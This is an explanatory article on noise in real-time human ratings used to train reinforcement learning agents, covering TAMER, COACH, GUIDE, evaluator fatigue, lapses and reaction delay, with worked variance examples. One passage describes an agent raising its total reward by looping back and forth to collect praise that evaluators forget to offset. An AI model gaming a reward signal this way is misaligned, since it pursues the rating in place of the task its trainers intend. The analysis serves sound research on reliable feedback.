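# Noise in real-time human ratings used to train reinforcement learning agents: fatigue, lapses of attention and differences between evaluators

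## How people train an agent with live ratings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after each action. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good rule, but almost anyone can tell good behaviour from bad by watching. So researchers have also let people supply the numbers. A person, called the evaluator, watches the agent on a screen and scores its behaviour as it acts. Each score is a rating, and this kind of feedback is called scalar feedback.

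Ratings are unreliable because evaluators get tired, look away and change their minds, and some are better judges than others. How much harm this does depends partly on how the learning algorithm uses each rating.

### One task: Find Treasure

*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) describes a software platform for experiments with people and learning agents. One of the platform's tasks, a simple maze search called Find Treasure, illustrates the training setup. A green character has to reach a brown chest in a maze. Shadow hides the map except for the character's surroundings and the places it has already visited. The character's starting point and the chest's position change with each attempt, or episode, which lasts at most 15 seconds.

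At every step the agent receives a state (here, the last three images of the partly revealed map) and chooses an action (the point to head for next). The environment returns a reward of −1 for each step and +10 for reaching the chest. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and its return is the total reward it collects in one episode. Agents in this task make about two decisions a second, so an episode can last roughly 30 steps. An agent that finds the chest in 8 steps gets a return of 10 − 8 = 2, and one that never finds it gets about −30.

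This reward measures the right thing but gives the agent little guidance. Until the agent first finds the chest by chance, it receives −1 for every step. An evaluator can immediately tell whether the character is exploring a new corridor or pacing in a dead end, but the reward is the same in both cases.

$Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, though algorithms usually discount later rewards a little. $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might choose in that state, so it measures how good the state is before the agent picks an action.

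### What an algorithm can do with a rating

Suppose the character turns into an unexplored corridor and the evaluator gives it 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1.

One option is to treat the 0.6 as something to predict. This is the approach of TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). TAMER fits a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ to the evaluator's ratings, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted rating:

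$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$$

A model trained to predict an evaluator's ratings is called a reward model. TAMER does not add up expected future ratings because, Knox and Stone argue, an attentive person has already looked ahead. If the corridor is a good choice because of where it leads, the rating reflects that. They had nine people train agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines a game. Other methods had learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached scores in the hundreds of thousands.

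*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the original linear model with a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from screen images. Nine people each spent 15 minutes rating an agent as it learned the Atari game Bowling, giving on the order of 1,000 ratings per session. Six of the nine trained an agent that played better than they did. This is a good argument for ratings in general, since the evaluator only has to judge the task, not perform it.

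TAMER assumes that a rating depends on nothing about the agent except its state and action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with a virtual dog that had to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells. Participants rated each move on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers scripted the dog to behave badly, passably or well for two episodes. In the third episode it always behaved passably, so every participant rated the same moves. The first of those moves got an average rating of +9.8 from participants whose dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved passably, and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well.

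From this they concluded that people rate an action against what the agent usually does. The matching quantity in reinforcement learning is the advantage, and their algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats each rating $f$ as an estimate of it:

$$f \approx A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

COACH then changes the policy directly, making an action more likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the size of the rating. For example, suppose that going left at a junction in the maze leads to an expected return of 2 and going right to −8. If the agent picks each way half the time, $V$ is −3 and the advantage of going left is 5. Once the agent goes left nine times out of ten, $V$ has risen to 1 and the advantage of going left has fallen to 1. An evaluator who praises the left turn less and less is therefore rating correctly by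 COACH's standard but inconsistently by TAMER's.

The ratings in the dog experiment don't match the advantage perfectly, though. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet those participants gave it −18.3. Their ratings seem to have combined a comparison to the dog's past behaviour with a judgement that the route was poor.

Still, how an algorithm interprets ratings has practical consequences. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a case in which TAMER makes a robot unlearn a behaviour. They trained the robot to stay put when it saw a ball, using a burst of rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed put. They rewarded this once, and the robot drove forward. The single reward was less than the burst TAMER had learned to predict, so the predicted rating for staying fell below that for driving forward.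 Under COACH, any positive rating for staying makes staying more likely.

COACH requires the ratings to track the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that the algorithm converges depends on this being true on average. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) later proved convergence for a variant of the method when the ratings equal the advantage exactly.

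*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. The Deep COACH agents learned two tasks in the video game Minecraft within 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than a hundred ratings of −1 or +1. Two of the paper's authors gave the ratings, and the robot's trainer in the COACH study was also a co-author. People who designed the algorithm and want the demonstration to work are probably among the most attentive evaluators, so these results are weak evidence about other evaluators.

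The remaining option is to treat the rating as reward. GUIDE, the system that Zhang, Ji and colleagues present in *GUIDE* (2024), adds it to whatever the environment pays out at that step:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{env}}$$

The step into the corridor is now worth −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 instead of −1, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns from the combined reward. Adding a person's reward to the environment's is an old idea. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), call it arguably the most common form of reward shaping, the practice of supplementing a reward function to speed up learning. It is appealing because the agent still learns from the task's own reward as well as the evaluator's opinion.

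The drawback is that the agent now tries to maximise the total of its future ratings, which Knox and Stone avoided. If an evaluator praises every approach to the chest but forgets to penalise some retreats, an agent can raise its total by going back and forth. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such loops led to unintended behaviour. The time penalty in Find Treasure should limit the problem, because a rating of +1 can at most cancel the −1 for the step (assuming the two are added unscaled, as in the formula). A mistaken rating also has wider effects in this scheme, because it changes the estimated value of both the action it lands on and the earlier actions that led there.

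### A session with GUIDE

GUIDE is most relevant to rating noise because its evaluators did not design it. Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no training in the algorithms or the tasks, and told them only to assess how well the agent was doing. Presumably each person had to decide alone what separated a rating of 0.3 from one of 0.6.

The evaluator watches the agent and hovers the mouse over a window that represents the scale from −1 to 1, moving the pointer as their opinion changes. The system records a rating at every decision the agent makes. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), a follow-up that reuses the data from these sessions, equates ten ratings with five seconds. That is two ratings a second, or about 1,200 over the ten minutes a person spends on Find Treasure.

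Earlier systems mostly used buttons for good and bad. Zhang and colleagues argue that finding the right button distracts people, and that allowing only two or three values loses information. Both points are plausible, but buttons have the advantage of showing when the trainer gives no rating. TAMER makes no update when no press arrives, because the trainer may not be paying attention. In GUIDE, a pointer left resting in the window presumably keeps producing its last value, and nothing distinguishes those ratings from considered ones.

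People also need time to see and react. GUIDE therefore shifts every rating back by one second in Find Treasure, to the decision about two steps earlier, and by two seconds in its version of Bowling. The researchers chose these values by trying the tasks themselves and applied them to all 50 evaluators, although reaction times differ from person to person. Deep TAMER instead applies each rating to everything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

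The policy updates throughout the session, so the evaluator rates a different version of the agent in the eighth minute than in the first. Meanwhile, a second neural network, GUIDE's reward model, trains on the same ratings to predict them from the state and action. After ten minutes the evaluator leaves, and the predicted ratings replace the real ones in the sum. Zhang and colleagues continued training this way for another ten minutes. Ji and Chen, who used their own reward models as well as GUIDE's, continued for 50.

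For the handover, Zhang and colleagues explicitly make the strong assumption that a person's ratings follow some function $H(s,a) = f$, with one value for each combination of state and action. If the evaluator rated the same move in the same state 0.6 in the second minute and −0.2 in the ninth, no such function exists, and the network has to fit contradictory examples. Whatever the network learns then guides the agent throughout the second phase, with nobody there to correct it.

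Even so, on the harder tasks GUIDE's agents reached success rates up to 30 percent higher than the same algorithm did without ratings, though the gain depended on who gave the ratings.

### Why rate live at all

A well-known alternative to live rating is to show an evaluator two short recorded clips of the agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the answers. Evaluators can take their time over each comparison, and they don't have to keep a numerical scale consistent from one rating to the next.

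Training from comparisons of clips requires a stock of clips and time to go through them, whereas a live rating can change what the agent does within seconds. Warnell and colleagues point out that the best-known version of the comparison method had to run a simulator in the background for around 10 million steps while it collected people's answers. Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps of real interaction and no simulator, which is important for a physical robot. Ji and Chen note that an agent that has to adapt while it is running may have no archive of past behaviour and no parallel copies of itself to generate clips for comparison.

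Because of this speed, nobody can check a rating when it is given. A researcher can show a clip twice to see whether the evaluator gives the same answer, or show it to someone else. In a live session, however, the next decision arrives half a second later. The agent may already have learned from the last rating, and with a random start and a hidden map, the same situation may never come up again. GUIDE also pairs each agent with one evaluator, so no second person rates the same moment. Someone could replay a recording afterwards and ask for new ratings, but the original ones would already have shaped the policy.

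Ji and Chen think that fatigue, lapses of attention and differences in cognitive ability make a person's ratings of the same behaviour vary (intra-evaluator noise) and make people disagree with one another (inter-evaluator noise). In their view, this lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance in ratings that comes from real differences in behaviour divided by the variance that comes from everything else, and an agent that learns directly from such ratings ends up with a worse policy. They make this claim in their introduction to motivate a new method, and cite earlier work for the causes. Their experiments compare ways of processing the ratings and do not measure how tired or attentive the evaluators were.

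## What counts as signal and what counts as noise in a rating

Suppose the character in Find Treasure turns back from a dead end and the evaluator rates the move 0.1. The move may have been mediocre. But this evaluator may also rate everything low, or dislike backtracking more than most people do, or have been slow to notice the dead end. A simple model gives each of these explanations its own term:

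$$x_{ijk} = \mu + q_i + o_j + t_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here $x_{ijk}$ is the $k$-th rating that evaluator $j$ gives to behaviour $i$, and $\mu$ is the average of all ratings. The other terms are deviations from that average:

- $q_i$ is the behaviour's true quality. For now, take this to mean the rating it would get on average from everyone who might have been the evaluator.
- $o_j$ is the evaluator's offset, a constant tendency to rate high or low.
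- $t_{ij}$ is the evaluator's own taste for this behaviour: how much more or less they like it than other people do, after allowing for the offset.
- $e_{ijk}$ is momentary error, which is whatever changes when the same person rates the same behaviour again.

A person's taste affects their rating every time they see the same behaviour, while momentary error varies from one rating to the next. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a paper about combining human and AI judgements, describes each annotator as having a score they would settle on given unlimited care, with their actual labels scattered around it. Taste is part of that score, and error is the scatter. Intra-evaluator noise is therefore the momentary error, while inter-evaluator noise also includes offsets and tastes.

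Real ratings are not such a simple sum. Yu, Aronson and colleagues, in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, point out that the step from 3 to 5 on a ten-point scale may not feel the same size as the step from 5 to 7. People also differ in how much of a scale they use. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people use a slider to show how much they preferred one robot path to another, and their model allows some users to push the slider all the way for a moderate difference. This tendency multiplies a person's ratings, so an offset can't represent it.

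Exam designers have used additive models like this one for decades. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus a single error. Generalizability theory splits that error by source, such as the choice of rater or task (Brennan, 2003, *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*). *Noise* (2021), a book about professional judgement by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, uses newer terms. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarises the book for cancer doctors. Level noise is the consistent difference between judges, which here is the spread of the offsets. Pattern noise is inconsistency in how judges handle particular cases. It covers both taste and momentary error, because it includes occasion noise, which comes from passing causes such as fatigue or time pressure.

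### A worked example

The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the variances of the other terms. The variances in the table are invented for illustration, on GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1. The last two columns use the rule that averaging $n$ uncorrelated errors divides their variance by $n$.

| Part of the rating | Name in *Noise* | Variance in one rating | Average of ten ratings by one person | Average of one rating from each of ten people |
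| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True quality | (signal) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Offset | Level noise | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Taste | Pattern noise, stable part | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Momentary error | Occasion noise | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Whether the offset counts as noise depends on the comparison. When one evaluator rates everything, the offset is the same in every rating and drops out of any comparison between behaviours:

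$$\frac{0.09}{0.03 + 0.08} \approx 0.82$$

If a researcher pools single ratings from different people, one behaviour may look better than another only because a more generous person rated it. The offset then belongs in the denominator:

$$\frac{0.09}{0.04 + 0.03 + 0.08} = 0.60$$

Brennan defines both versions and calls the errors relative and absolute. Whether a constant offset matters also depends on the learning algorithm. An offset of +0.2 can't change which action TAMER picks, because it raises every predicted rating equally. In GUIDE, which adds the rating to the environment's reward, the same offset would reduce the penalty for each step in the maze from 1 to 0.8.

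Many studies report an intraclass correlation instead, which is the variance of interest as a share of the total. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish a consistency version, which leaves out the offset, from an absolute agreement version, which includes it. In the example these are 0.09/0.20 = 0.45 and 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. Dividing an intraclass correlation $\rho$ by $1-\rho$ converts it into a signal-to-noise ratio, which gives 0.82 and 0.60 again. Liljequist and colleagues regard reliability as evidently poor when the unwanted variance is at least as large as the variance of interest, which is the case for both versions here.

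Ratios this low may not be unusual when people judge performance. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance review rating relates to actual performance. If that means a quarter of the variance, the ratio of signal to noise is one third.

### Why repetition cannot remove taste

If the same evaluator rates each behaviour ten times, the within-person ratio rises from 0.82 to about 2.4 (0.09/0.038). If ten people each rate it once, the pooled ratio rises from 0.60 to 6 (0.09/0.015).

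This comparison is still too favourable to the single evaluator, because the 2.4 ignores the offset. If the offset counts as noise, the ratio for ten repeats is only about 1.2. If the same ten people rate every behaviour, their average offset is constant and cancels out, so the group's ratio rises to about 8.2.

Averaging repeated ratings removes only the error that changes between them. If an evaluator dislikes backtracking and rates it ten times, the dislike affects all ten ratings, and their average precisely estimates that person's opinion of backtracking. With unlimited repeats, the momentary error vanishes and the ratio approaches 0.09/0.03 = 3, so one person can't beat the ten people by giving more ratings.

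Brennan describes a real case with the same structure, a science test in which raters scored students on practical tasks. Some students did well on some tasks and badly on others, and this was by far the largest source of error. Brennan estimates that with five tasks and three raters, or 15 scores per student, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 2.3 (converted from a reliability coefficient of 0.70). With ten tasks and one rater, it would be about 4, from only 10 scores. Extra raters couldn't remove error that came from the choice of tasks, just as extra ratings can't remove error that comes from the choice of evaluator.

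Experiments on a much simpler judgement also support this. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many they had seen. The average of several answers from one person was more accurate than a single answer, and the average across people was more accurate still. In a second experiment, participants first practised with feedback. They became much more accurate and gave nearly the same answer each time, and averaging one person's answers no longer helped. In the model's terms, practice had left little momentary error to average out.

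### Telling taste from error

If each evaluator rates each behaviour only once, $t_{ij}$ and $e_{ijk}$ always appear together and cannot be estimated separately. To separate them, a researcher needs several evaluators who each rate the same behaviours at least twice.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, did this with pictures. They asked 95 women to rate 100 male faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract artworks for liking, then to repeat the ratings a week later. Among participants told to follow their own taste, shared taste accounted for 45% of the variance in face ratings, personal taste for 26% and error for 18%. For the artworks, the figures were 16%, 47% and 23%. By the formula above, endless repetition by one person would bring the ratio to about 1.7 for faces but only 0.34 for abstract art. Judging a move in a maze is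 probably more like judging faces than abstract art, since evaluators at least share a goal, but that is a guess.

Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, note that someone who gives high attractiveness ratings throughout may find people more attractive or may just use the scale differently. They therefore counted only the interaction between rater and stimulus as personal taste, not the rater's overall offset.

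A GUIDE session has one evaluator and no planned repeats, so it can't provide the data for this kind of analysis. Measurements of people's consistency come from experiments that show them the same recorded behaviour more than once.

Similar agents do not show that the evaluators' ratings were reliable, because quite inconsistent people could produce similar agents if each gave enough ratings. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* suggests this possibility. In its simulations, random noise in individual decisions cancelled out over repeated encounters, so noisier individuals did not produce more variable outcomes for the population.

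The signal-to-noise ratio also depends on the agent. A beginner does some things well and others terribly, which makes the variance of true quality large. Suppose training halves the spread of behaviour, and with it the standard deviations of both quality and taste. Their variances fall to a quarter, while the momentary error stays at 0.08:

$$\frac{0.0225}{0.0075 + 0.08} \approx 0.26$$

The ratio has dropped from 0.82 to 0.26 even though the evaluator is as careful as before. This calculation is hypothetical, but Lavan and Sutherland found that both shared and personal contributions to voice ratings were smaller when the voices varied less. A falling ratio late in a session is therefore not by itself evidence of fatigue.

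A measure of noise can also be wrong if it counts differences in the behaviour being rated as noise. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) examined a formula for pattern noise that uses the standard deviation of the items' average labels. If everyone agrees that 60 of 100 statements are plausible and 40 are not, the formula gives 0.49, and if everyone agrees that 90 are plausible, it gives 0.3. The raters don't disagree in either case, so both numbers reflect only the mix of statements.

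### Lapses

The model so far assumes that every rating depends on the agent's behaviour, but during a lapse of attention the rating may have nothing to do with what the agent did. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), which studies human ratings of AI output, likewise separates such lapses from real differences in how people interpret a task.

Let $g$ be the average rating of a good action and $b$ that of a bad one when the evaluator is attending. Suppose a share $L$ of ratings comes from lapses, which are equally common for both actions and have the same average $m$ for both. The expected gap between the two actions is then

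$$[(1-L)g + Lm] - [(1-L)b + Lm] = (1-L)(g-b)$$

This follows from the assumptions and isn't an experimental result. With $g = 0.6$, $b = -0.2$ and lapses in a quarter of ratings, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6. The good action is still ahead on average, but the number of ratings needed to detect a gap is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. If the scatter of the ratings stays the same, the learner needs about 1.8 times as many.

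If an evaluator giving binary feedback in effect tosses a coin during lapses, half of those labels will be wrong on average. If lapses affect a quarter of ratings and all the attentive labels are correct, the flip rate (the share of labels that are the opposite of the correct one) is 12.5%.

This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that lapses are equally likely during good and bad actions. An evaluator may well pay attention when the character gets stuck and lose interest while it explores sensibly. If the pointer is still on a low value from the last mistake, good behaviour then receives bad ratings. Suppose this happens for 60% of good actions, with the pointer at −0.8, and never for bad ones. The good action's average is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.24, slightly below the bad action's −0.2. These numbers are extreme, and milder ones would shrink the gap without reversing the order.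 Where the order does reverse, collecting more ratings of the same kind only makes the learner more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Errors that persist

Dividing the error variance by the number of ratings is correct only when the errors are uncorrelated. In GUIDE they are almost certainly correlated, because a person who places the pointer too high will often still have it too high half a second later.

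Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors in neighbouring ratings, and suppose the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step, to $r^2$ for ratings two steps apart, $r^3$ for three, and so on. For a long series, statisticians use the approximation

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent errors whose average would be equally precise. For the roughly 1,200 ratings in a ten-minute GUIDE session, $r = 0.9$ gives

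$$1200 \times \frac{0.1}{1.9} \approx 63$$

or roughly one independent rating every ten seconds. The 0.9 is an assumption about GUIDE's evaluators, not a measurement, and the answer is very sensitive to it: a correlation of 0.5 would give 400 independent ratings, and 0.99 would give 6. So the number of ratings a system records says little about how much information it has collected.

Waiting longer between judgements should make their errors more independent, and there is some evidence that it does. *Measuring the crowd within again*, a replication study, describes the original experiment by Vul and Pashler, who asked people to guess the answers to general knowledge questions twice. Averaging the two guesses reduced error more when the second came three weeks after the first than when it came immediately.

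Persistent errors can also make neighbouring actions easier to compare. If the pointer is 0.2 too high during two consecutive actions, the error cancels when the learner compares them. If each rating has an error variance of 0.08, the difference between two ratings has an error variance of 0.16 when their errors are independent, but only 0.016 when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The figure of 63 therefore applies to averages over long stretches of a session, and comparisons between neighbouring moments can be much more precise. However, a pointer that moves slowly also blurs real differences between neighbouring actions.

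### Errors that do not average out

All the noise discussed so far shrinks with enough independent ratings from enough people. Bias is the error that remains. Wahid and colleagues give the standard formula for the average squared error of a judgement:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose all evaluators in Find Treasure believe that backtracking is a mistake, even out of a dead end, and rate it 0.3 too low. Using the variances from the example, a single rating from a random person has a mean squared error of 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24. Averaging ten people brings this down to 0.105. A thousand people bring it to just over 0.09, and it can't go lower.

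The same mistake can be noise or bias, depending on how widely evaluators share it. If half the evaluators rated backtracking too low and half rated it too high by the same amount, their errors would cancel out in a large group's average. One person's offset is a bias when that person is the only evaluator, but becomes noise in a large pool where some people are generous and others strict. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models used as graders. Random variation shrinks as researchers average over more prompts and repetitions, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, shrinks only if they vary that choice. By analogy, if a misleading instruction caused the prejudice against backtracking, adding evaluators who receive the same instruction would not help, but rewording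 it might.

Drift is harder to classify. Suppose an evaluator becomes steadily stricter, so that the same behaviour gets 0.4 less after ten minutes than at the start. A constant offset would not affect comparisons between this person's ratings, but with this drift an action in the ninth minute gets 0.32 less than an equally good one in the first. The agent is usually improving over the same period, so drift hides some of the improvement. Collecting more ratings per minute doesn't correct this. Adding evaluators helps only if some become stricter and others more lenient. If everyone tires or raises their expectations in the same way, the drift is a shared bias.

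Leder and colleagues found that changes in a person's overall rating level between their two sessions accounted for only about 1% of the variance when people followed their own taste. Those participants had five seconds to look at each picture and no learning agent to raise their expectations, so drift could easily be larger in live training.

### Whose idea of quality

True quality, $q_i$, is defined as the average opinion of all possible evaluators, so if they all share the prejudice against backtracking, it becomes part of $q_i$ and counts as signal in the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio therefore measures how well ratings reflect what people in general think of the behaviour, even if they are wrong.

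In Find Treasure, ratings can be checked against the task itself. The chest is in one place, and the environment's reward makes some moves better than others, whatever people think of them. But whether a rating is correct still depends on the learning algorithm. If a rater gradually praises a move less after the agent has mastered it, the change counts as drift under TAMER but can be correct under COACH.

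Many tasks have no such check. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* distinguishes predictive judgements, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, which may have no true value to be compared with. Rating how gracefully a robot moves is an evaluative judgement. Even labels that look factual can be doubtful. Kejriwal and colleagues mention a test of social common sense on which people score 90% or lower, and argue that it is hard to call their remaining answers wrong when the answer key also came from people.

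If the agent will serve only the person who trains it, the natural standard is that person's own considered opinion. Wilde and colleagues use this standard. Their robot tries to learn a single user's preferences, and the noise in their model is scatter around that user's view. In generalizability theory, this is called fixing the rater, and it moves taste from the denominator of the ratio to the numerator. In the worked example, the ratio for one rating rises from 0.82 to (0.09 + 0.03)/0.08 = 1.5, and ten repeats raise it to 15. The ceiling of 3 disappears because the ratings no longer have to represent anyone else's opinion.

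Whether differences in taste count as noise depends on whom the agent should serve. The robot in Wilde and colleagues' example fetches drinks in a kitchen and can carry them over the stove or around it. Suppose half of its users rate the route over the stove 0.5 because it is quicker, and the other half rate it −0.5 because the robot might knock a pan. The average rating is zero, which doesn't match any user's preference, and adding more users only makes that average more precise.

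## Fatigue, lapses and late ratings during a session

An evaluator's momentary error probably changes in size over a session. People who watch a screen for long enough start to miss things, and psychologists have measured this decline since the 1940s. A tired or distracted evaluator may give no rating, rate too late, or fail to update an earlier rating.

### What long watching does to people

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by radar operators who missed signals late in a watch. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face one step per second and pressed a key when it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times in each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last half hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time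 the vigilance decrement.

Teichner reviewed such experiments in 1974 and concluded that at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang (1983) showed people blurred digits at a fast pace and found a decline within about five minutes. Attention also comes and goes. Thomson, Seli and colleagues (2014) interrupted people during a monotonous task to ask what they were thinking about, and found that reports of mind-wandering and errors both became more common as the session went on.

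Missing more signals does not have to mean seeing them less well. A person may see the double jump as clearly as before but want to be surer before pressing. Researchers separate the two by also counting false alarms, and they measure the ability to tell signal from non-signal as

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose hits fall from 84% to 74% while false alarms fall from 5% to 2.5% (the false alarm rates are invented). Then $d'$ goes from 2.64 to 2.60, so the person has become more cautious and hardly any less perceptive. If false alarms had stayed at 5%, $d'$ would have dropped to 2.29. Both things happen in practice: See, Howe and colleagues (1995) pooled earlier experiments and found real losses of sensitivity, though the size depended on the task. For live training, a more cautious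 evaluator with a button would give fewer ratings, while a less perceptive one would give more wrong ones.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to rating an agent. Mackworth's participants had almost nothing to do, whereas an evaluator in GUIDE moves a pointer continuously and watches an agent whose behavior changes and usually improves. The sessions are also short. According to Ji and Chen, each evaluator rated Bowling for 5 minutes and two maze games for 10 minutes each, or 25 minutes in total, with breaks between games and a series of cognitive tests beforehand. Judging by the laboratory evidence, 25 minutes is long enough for attention to slip, but the breaks should help.

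Records of people labelling images suggest that severe declines are rare in short sessions. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 small photographs by category. Only 18 (0.7%) lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first hundred images and the second. If every worker had the group's average accuracy of about 95%, chance would produce one or two such falls, so most of the 18 are probably real. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for some 20 images and then recovered completely, which looks like a lapse. That worker passed nine of the ten attention checks placed among the photographs, so occasional checks can easily miss a short lapse.

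Naming a photograph of a frog is easy, however, and near-perfect accuracy can hide a lot of fatigue. Performance changes more on harder judgements made over longer periods. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

### Missing ratings

When an evaluator who rates by pressing a button looks away, they leave a gap in the ratings. Deep TAMER, as Warnell and colleagues define it, makes no update for an action that falls outside every rating's window. If gaps occur at random, they only reduce the amount of data. An evaluator who is away for a quarter of the session supplies a quarter fewer ratings.

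Gaps in the ratings do more harm when they depend on what the agent is doing. If the evaluator looks up mainly when the agent gets stuck, the ratings may all be correct, but the model has few examples of good behaviour to learn from.

Treating silence as a rating of zero would add another error. An algorithm that adds ratings to the environment's reward effectively does this, because an unrated step adds nothing to the sum. A good move then receives less reward during a lapse than when the evaluator is watching, and a bad move receives no penalty from the evaluator.

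### Late ratings

GUIDE allows one second for the evaluator's reaction in the maze games, which means moving each rating back by two decisions.

Suppose an evaluator actually takes 1.5 seconds. Their opinion of a decision appears three decisions later, GUIDE moves it back by two, and it lands on the next decision. The same thing happens to every rating in the session:

| What the character does | Rating the evaluator intends | Rating GUIDE assigns |
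| --- | --- | --- |
| Explores a corridor | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Continues along it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Enters a known dead end | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Turns back | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Takes a new corridor | 0.6 | 0.5 |

(The first row assumes that the move before it also deserved 0.6.) The praise for exploring is applied to the mistake, and the blame for the mistake is applied to the recovery, even though the evaluator's judgement is sound. If the evaluator takes only half a second to respond, each rating is instead applied to the decision before the one it was meant for.

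The harm from this shift depends on how fast the behaviour changes. In the table, the shift does no harm while the character keeps exploring, and most of the harm occurs where the character switches between good and bad moves. The worst case is a character that alternates between a step forward and a step back, because every rating is then applied to the opposite kind of move.

For something in between, suppose that the qualities of neighbouring decisions have a correlation of 0.8. A rating shifted by one decision then reflects only 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the quality of the decision it lands on, and the other 36% becomes noise. With the illustrative variances used earlier (0.09 for quality, 0.03 for taste and 0.08 for momentary error), the signal-to-noise ratio for one evaluator becomes

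$$\frac{0.64 \times 0.09}{0.03 + 0.08 + 0.36 \times 0.09} \approx 0.40$$

Half a second of unexpected delay has cut the ratio from 0.82 to 0.40, about as much harm as doubling all the other noise.

The learning algorithm can partly compensate for late ratings. TAMER considers only the predicted rating for the action itself, so a penalty that arrives one decision late is assigned to the wrong action. GUIDE's agent maximises the sum of future rewards, which still includes a penalty that arrives one step after the mistake. If the penalty would arrive at that step whatever the agent did next, it also doesn't affect the agent's choice between turning back and staying put. This works well only if the agent can tell from the current state what it just did. In the maze games, GUIDE's agents receive the last three images, which should help. Ratings that arrive too early are harder to correct for,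 because the value of an action does not include rewards from before it.

### How different systems allow for delay

Zhang and colleagues defend GUIDE's fixed shift by arguing that a constant delay is a reasonable assumption when people rate continuously, and that it avoids the complicated windows of earlier systems. They acknowledge that the time people need varies between individuals and tasks, which is why they use a longer shift of two seconds for Bowling. This variation may matter, because in the fast-changing hide-and-seek game, agents did better when their evaluators had scored well on a reaction-time test. Zhang and colleagues think that faster people's ratings matched the right moments better. That is plausible, but they did not measure anyone's rating delay, and quick people may also judge better.

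Deep TAMER avoids guessing a single delay. It treats every delay in its window of 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely, and it weights each action by the chance that the rating refers to it:

$$w = \int_{t^f - t^e}^{t^f - t^s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt$$

Here $t^f$ is the time of the rating, $t^s$ and $t^e$ are the times at which the action's interval starts and ends, and $f_{\text{delay}}$ is the assumed probability density of the delay. The window is 3.8 seconds long, so at two decisions a second, an interval that lies entirely inside it has a weight of 0.5/3.8 ≈ 0.13. One rating therefore covers seven or eight decisions, nearly always including the one the evaluator meant. Over many ratings the intended action keeps recurring while the others vary, so the model can in principle learn to distinguish them, but this takes more ratings.

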